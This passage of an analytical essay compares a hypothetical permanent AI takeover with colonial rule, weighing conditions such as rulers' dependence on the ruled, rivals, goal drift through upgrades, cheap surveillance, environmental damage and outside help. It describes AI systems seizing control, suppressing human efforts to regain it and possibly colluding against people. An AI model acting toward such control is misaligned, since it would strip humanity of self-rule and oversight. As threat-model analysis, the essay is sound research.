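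Finnveden and his colleagues conclude that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt such an institution. This is plausible, and it would prevent an ending like that of Portugal's empire, where younger officers no longer believed in the war. But a human attempt at recovery would be deliberate action, and so would a rival's attack. The argument therefore rules out decay from within, but not threats from subjects or rivals. In the hazard-rate model, it lowers one part of the hazard without showing that the total falls towards zero.

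It may also be easier to preserve the words of a goal than its meaning. Davidson observes that people a thousand years ago might have said that only God was good, and that later discoveries changed what many of their descendants believed. An AI ruler could make similarly surprising discoveries. It could keep working copies of its original self and ask them how to interpret its goals in new circumstances, which no human dynasty could do with its founder. Their answers would be consistent, but a very old system might not understand the new circumstances well.

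Turnover could return if an AI ruler tried to upgrade itself. The economist Joshua Gans argued in 2018 that an AI system faces the same problem of control as its makers. To gain more power, it might have to build a more capable system, which could then overpower it. A cautious system might therefore refuse to build a successor. Exact copies avoid the problem, since they start with the same goals, but a ruler that only copied itself would stop improving and could fall behind a rival that took the risk. A ruler with no rivals could stop improving without that danger. It might also solve the control problem, since it would have much longer to work on it than its makers did.

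This condition also depends on cost. Britain and France gave up colonies partly because holding them had become expensive and because the officials could go home. Machines that do not tire or draw pensions could make control very cheap. The police drones in the discussion of Cotra's essay would take a tiny share of their owners' resources if the owners controlled the Solar System's resources, though early on they would have only part of the Earth's.

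Bales describes one case in which AI systems might still benefit from leaving. If people kept weapons destructive enough to retaliate after an attack, the systems might decide that the Earth was not worth the fight and take the rest of the galaxy instead, much as a colonial power might give up a troublesome colony. People would govern themselves on one planet but have no say in what happened elsewhere, which Bales still counts as a form of disenfranchisement.

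### Different bodies

Colonial rulers also had the same bodily needs as the people they ruled, a condition the list of six leaves out. Settlers took land to farm it, and the same fields could feed the people they had taken it from. When Zimbabwe's white government fell in 1980, the country still had soil, water and breathable air. Colonists sometimes destroyed what a people lived on, as when commercial hunters wiped out the bison herds, but they could not make a region uninhabitable for others without making it uninhabitable for themselves.

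AI systems need electricity, metals and cooling. *Gradual Disempowerment* warns that they might outcompete people for land, energy and raw materials, making food and housing unaffordable even in a booming economy. Their energy use might also heat the planet. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power. If machines used sixty times as much from nuclear fusion, or any other source that adds heat to the Earth, they would add about 2.4 watts of heat per square metre of the planet's surface, roughly the warming effect of all the carbon dioxide people have added to the air so far. If power use grew by 10% a year, it would reach this level in 43 years, and ten times this level 24 years later.

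AI rulers would not have to do this. They could move their industry into space, where there is far more energy, and they might want to keep the Earth cool for the sake of their own equipment. Cotra similarly argues that the Earth's resources are meagre compared with those of the rest of the universe, so a powerful AI system would give up very little by sparing it. This is more reassuring about the distant future than about the first decades, when nearly all the accessible mines, factories and power stations would still be on Earth.

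Environmental damage could also outlast AI rule. The end of Spanish rule gave surviving peoples at least a chance to recover, but the end of AI rule would not if the damage had made Earth uninhabitable.

### Nobody outside

Colonial rule never covered the whole world, so its opponents could usually find help somewhere. Menelik bought French rifles, the Maya of eastern Yucatán bought British guns in Belize, and Indonesian nationalists benefited from American pressure on the Dutch. Even at the height of European power, the existence of independent states showed that European rule was not inevitable.

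An AI takeover, as defined here, would mean control over all of humanity's future, so no free human state could send weapons or offer refuge. The only outsiders would be other AI systems, if there were any. Outside help might still be available if the takeover happened in stages. Albuquerque held harbours for years while the rulers inland kept their armies. Similarly, if AI systems controlled only a few countries, the others would be free to resist. Their governments would have to recognize the danger and act together in time, which the states of central Mexico failed to do in 1520.

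### Why survival would not be enough

Several of these differences suggest that an AI takeover would be worse than colonial conquest, but it need not mean extermination. In the discussion of her essay, Cotra said she was not at all confident that an AI system with overwhelming power would kill everyone. She used "takeover" to mean the steps AI systems would take, while still vulnerable, to stop people from regaining control. Those steps would probably involve violence, perhaps on the scale of past conquests by technologically stronger groups, most of which did not kill every member of the weaker group.

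Her comparison is fair to the historical record, which includes a 90% fall in the population of central Mexico over a century as well as many milder cases. Someone replied that killing people would be simpler than containing them indefinitely while leaving room for lives they found worthwhile. That depends on how many resources containment would take and on whether the rulers valued human life at all. The reply also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that if a powerful ruler could not safely contain living people for ever, subjugation would not be permanent as long as they lived.

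Suppose that, in Cotra's milder outcome, ten billion people lived in peace and comfort under AI rule after a short war, with their languages and religions intact. Humanity would be doing well by three of the four measures of recovery. On the fourth, self-rule, it would be in the same position as the Nahua under Spanish rule, who could not choose or remove the government above their own towns. Survival matters because it keeps recovery possible; the Taíno chiefdoms and the Beothuk did not survive, so they could not recover. Whether survivors could ever recover would depend on the other conditions.

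### The conditions compared

The third column describes AI systems that no longer depend on people, except where it says otherwise.

| Condition | Role in colonial history | Likely position under AI rule | What evidence would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulers need the ruled | Kept many peoples alive and gave workers some bargaining power, but also gave rulers a reason to stay | Holds today, and fails if AI systems can run research, factories and power supplies | How much of that work, including repairs, goes on without people |
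| The ruled are a majority | Made it hard for a small minority to keep control, especially once people expected elections | Weak if copies and robots do most work, stronger while robots are few | The hardware each copy needs, the number of robots, and who can vote |
| Weapons, skills and ideas spread | Narrowed the gap in some wars and trained nationalist leaders | People start with the knowledge, but a ruler could control the chips | Whether people outside the ruler's control can make advanced chips and run strong AI systems |
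| Rulers have rivals | Weakened empires through war and gave colonized peoples foreign backers | Uncertain, and less useful if people have little to offer an ally | Whether AI systems from different developers collude against people or side with them |
| Some rulers object | Changed laws, mostly where this suited the rulers' interests | Possible if training instils human values, unlikely if all rulers are copies with other goals | Reliable tests of what AI systems value, including when they have real power |
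| Rule is costly and rulers change | Let later generations and governments decide to leave | Probably much weaker, unless upgrades change the rulers' goals | Whether goals stay the same through many upgrades, and what surveillance costs |
| Rulers and ruled have the same bodily needs | Left land that survivors could live on | Absent, though rulers might still protect the environment | How much land, energy and heat AI industry adds on Earth, and whether it moves into space |
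| Part of the world stays outside | Supplied weapons, refuge and diplomatic pressure | Absent after a complete takeover, present during a partial one | Whether control spreads everywhere at once or country by country |
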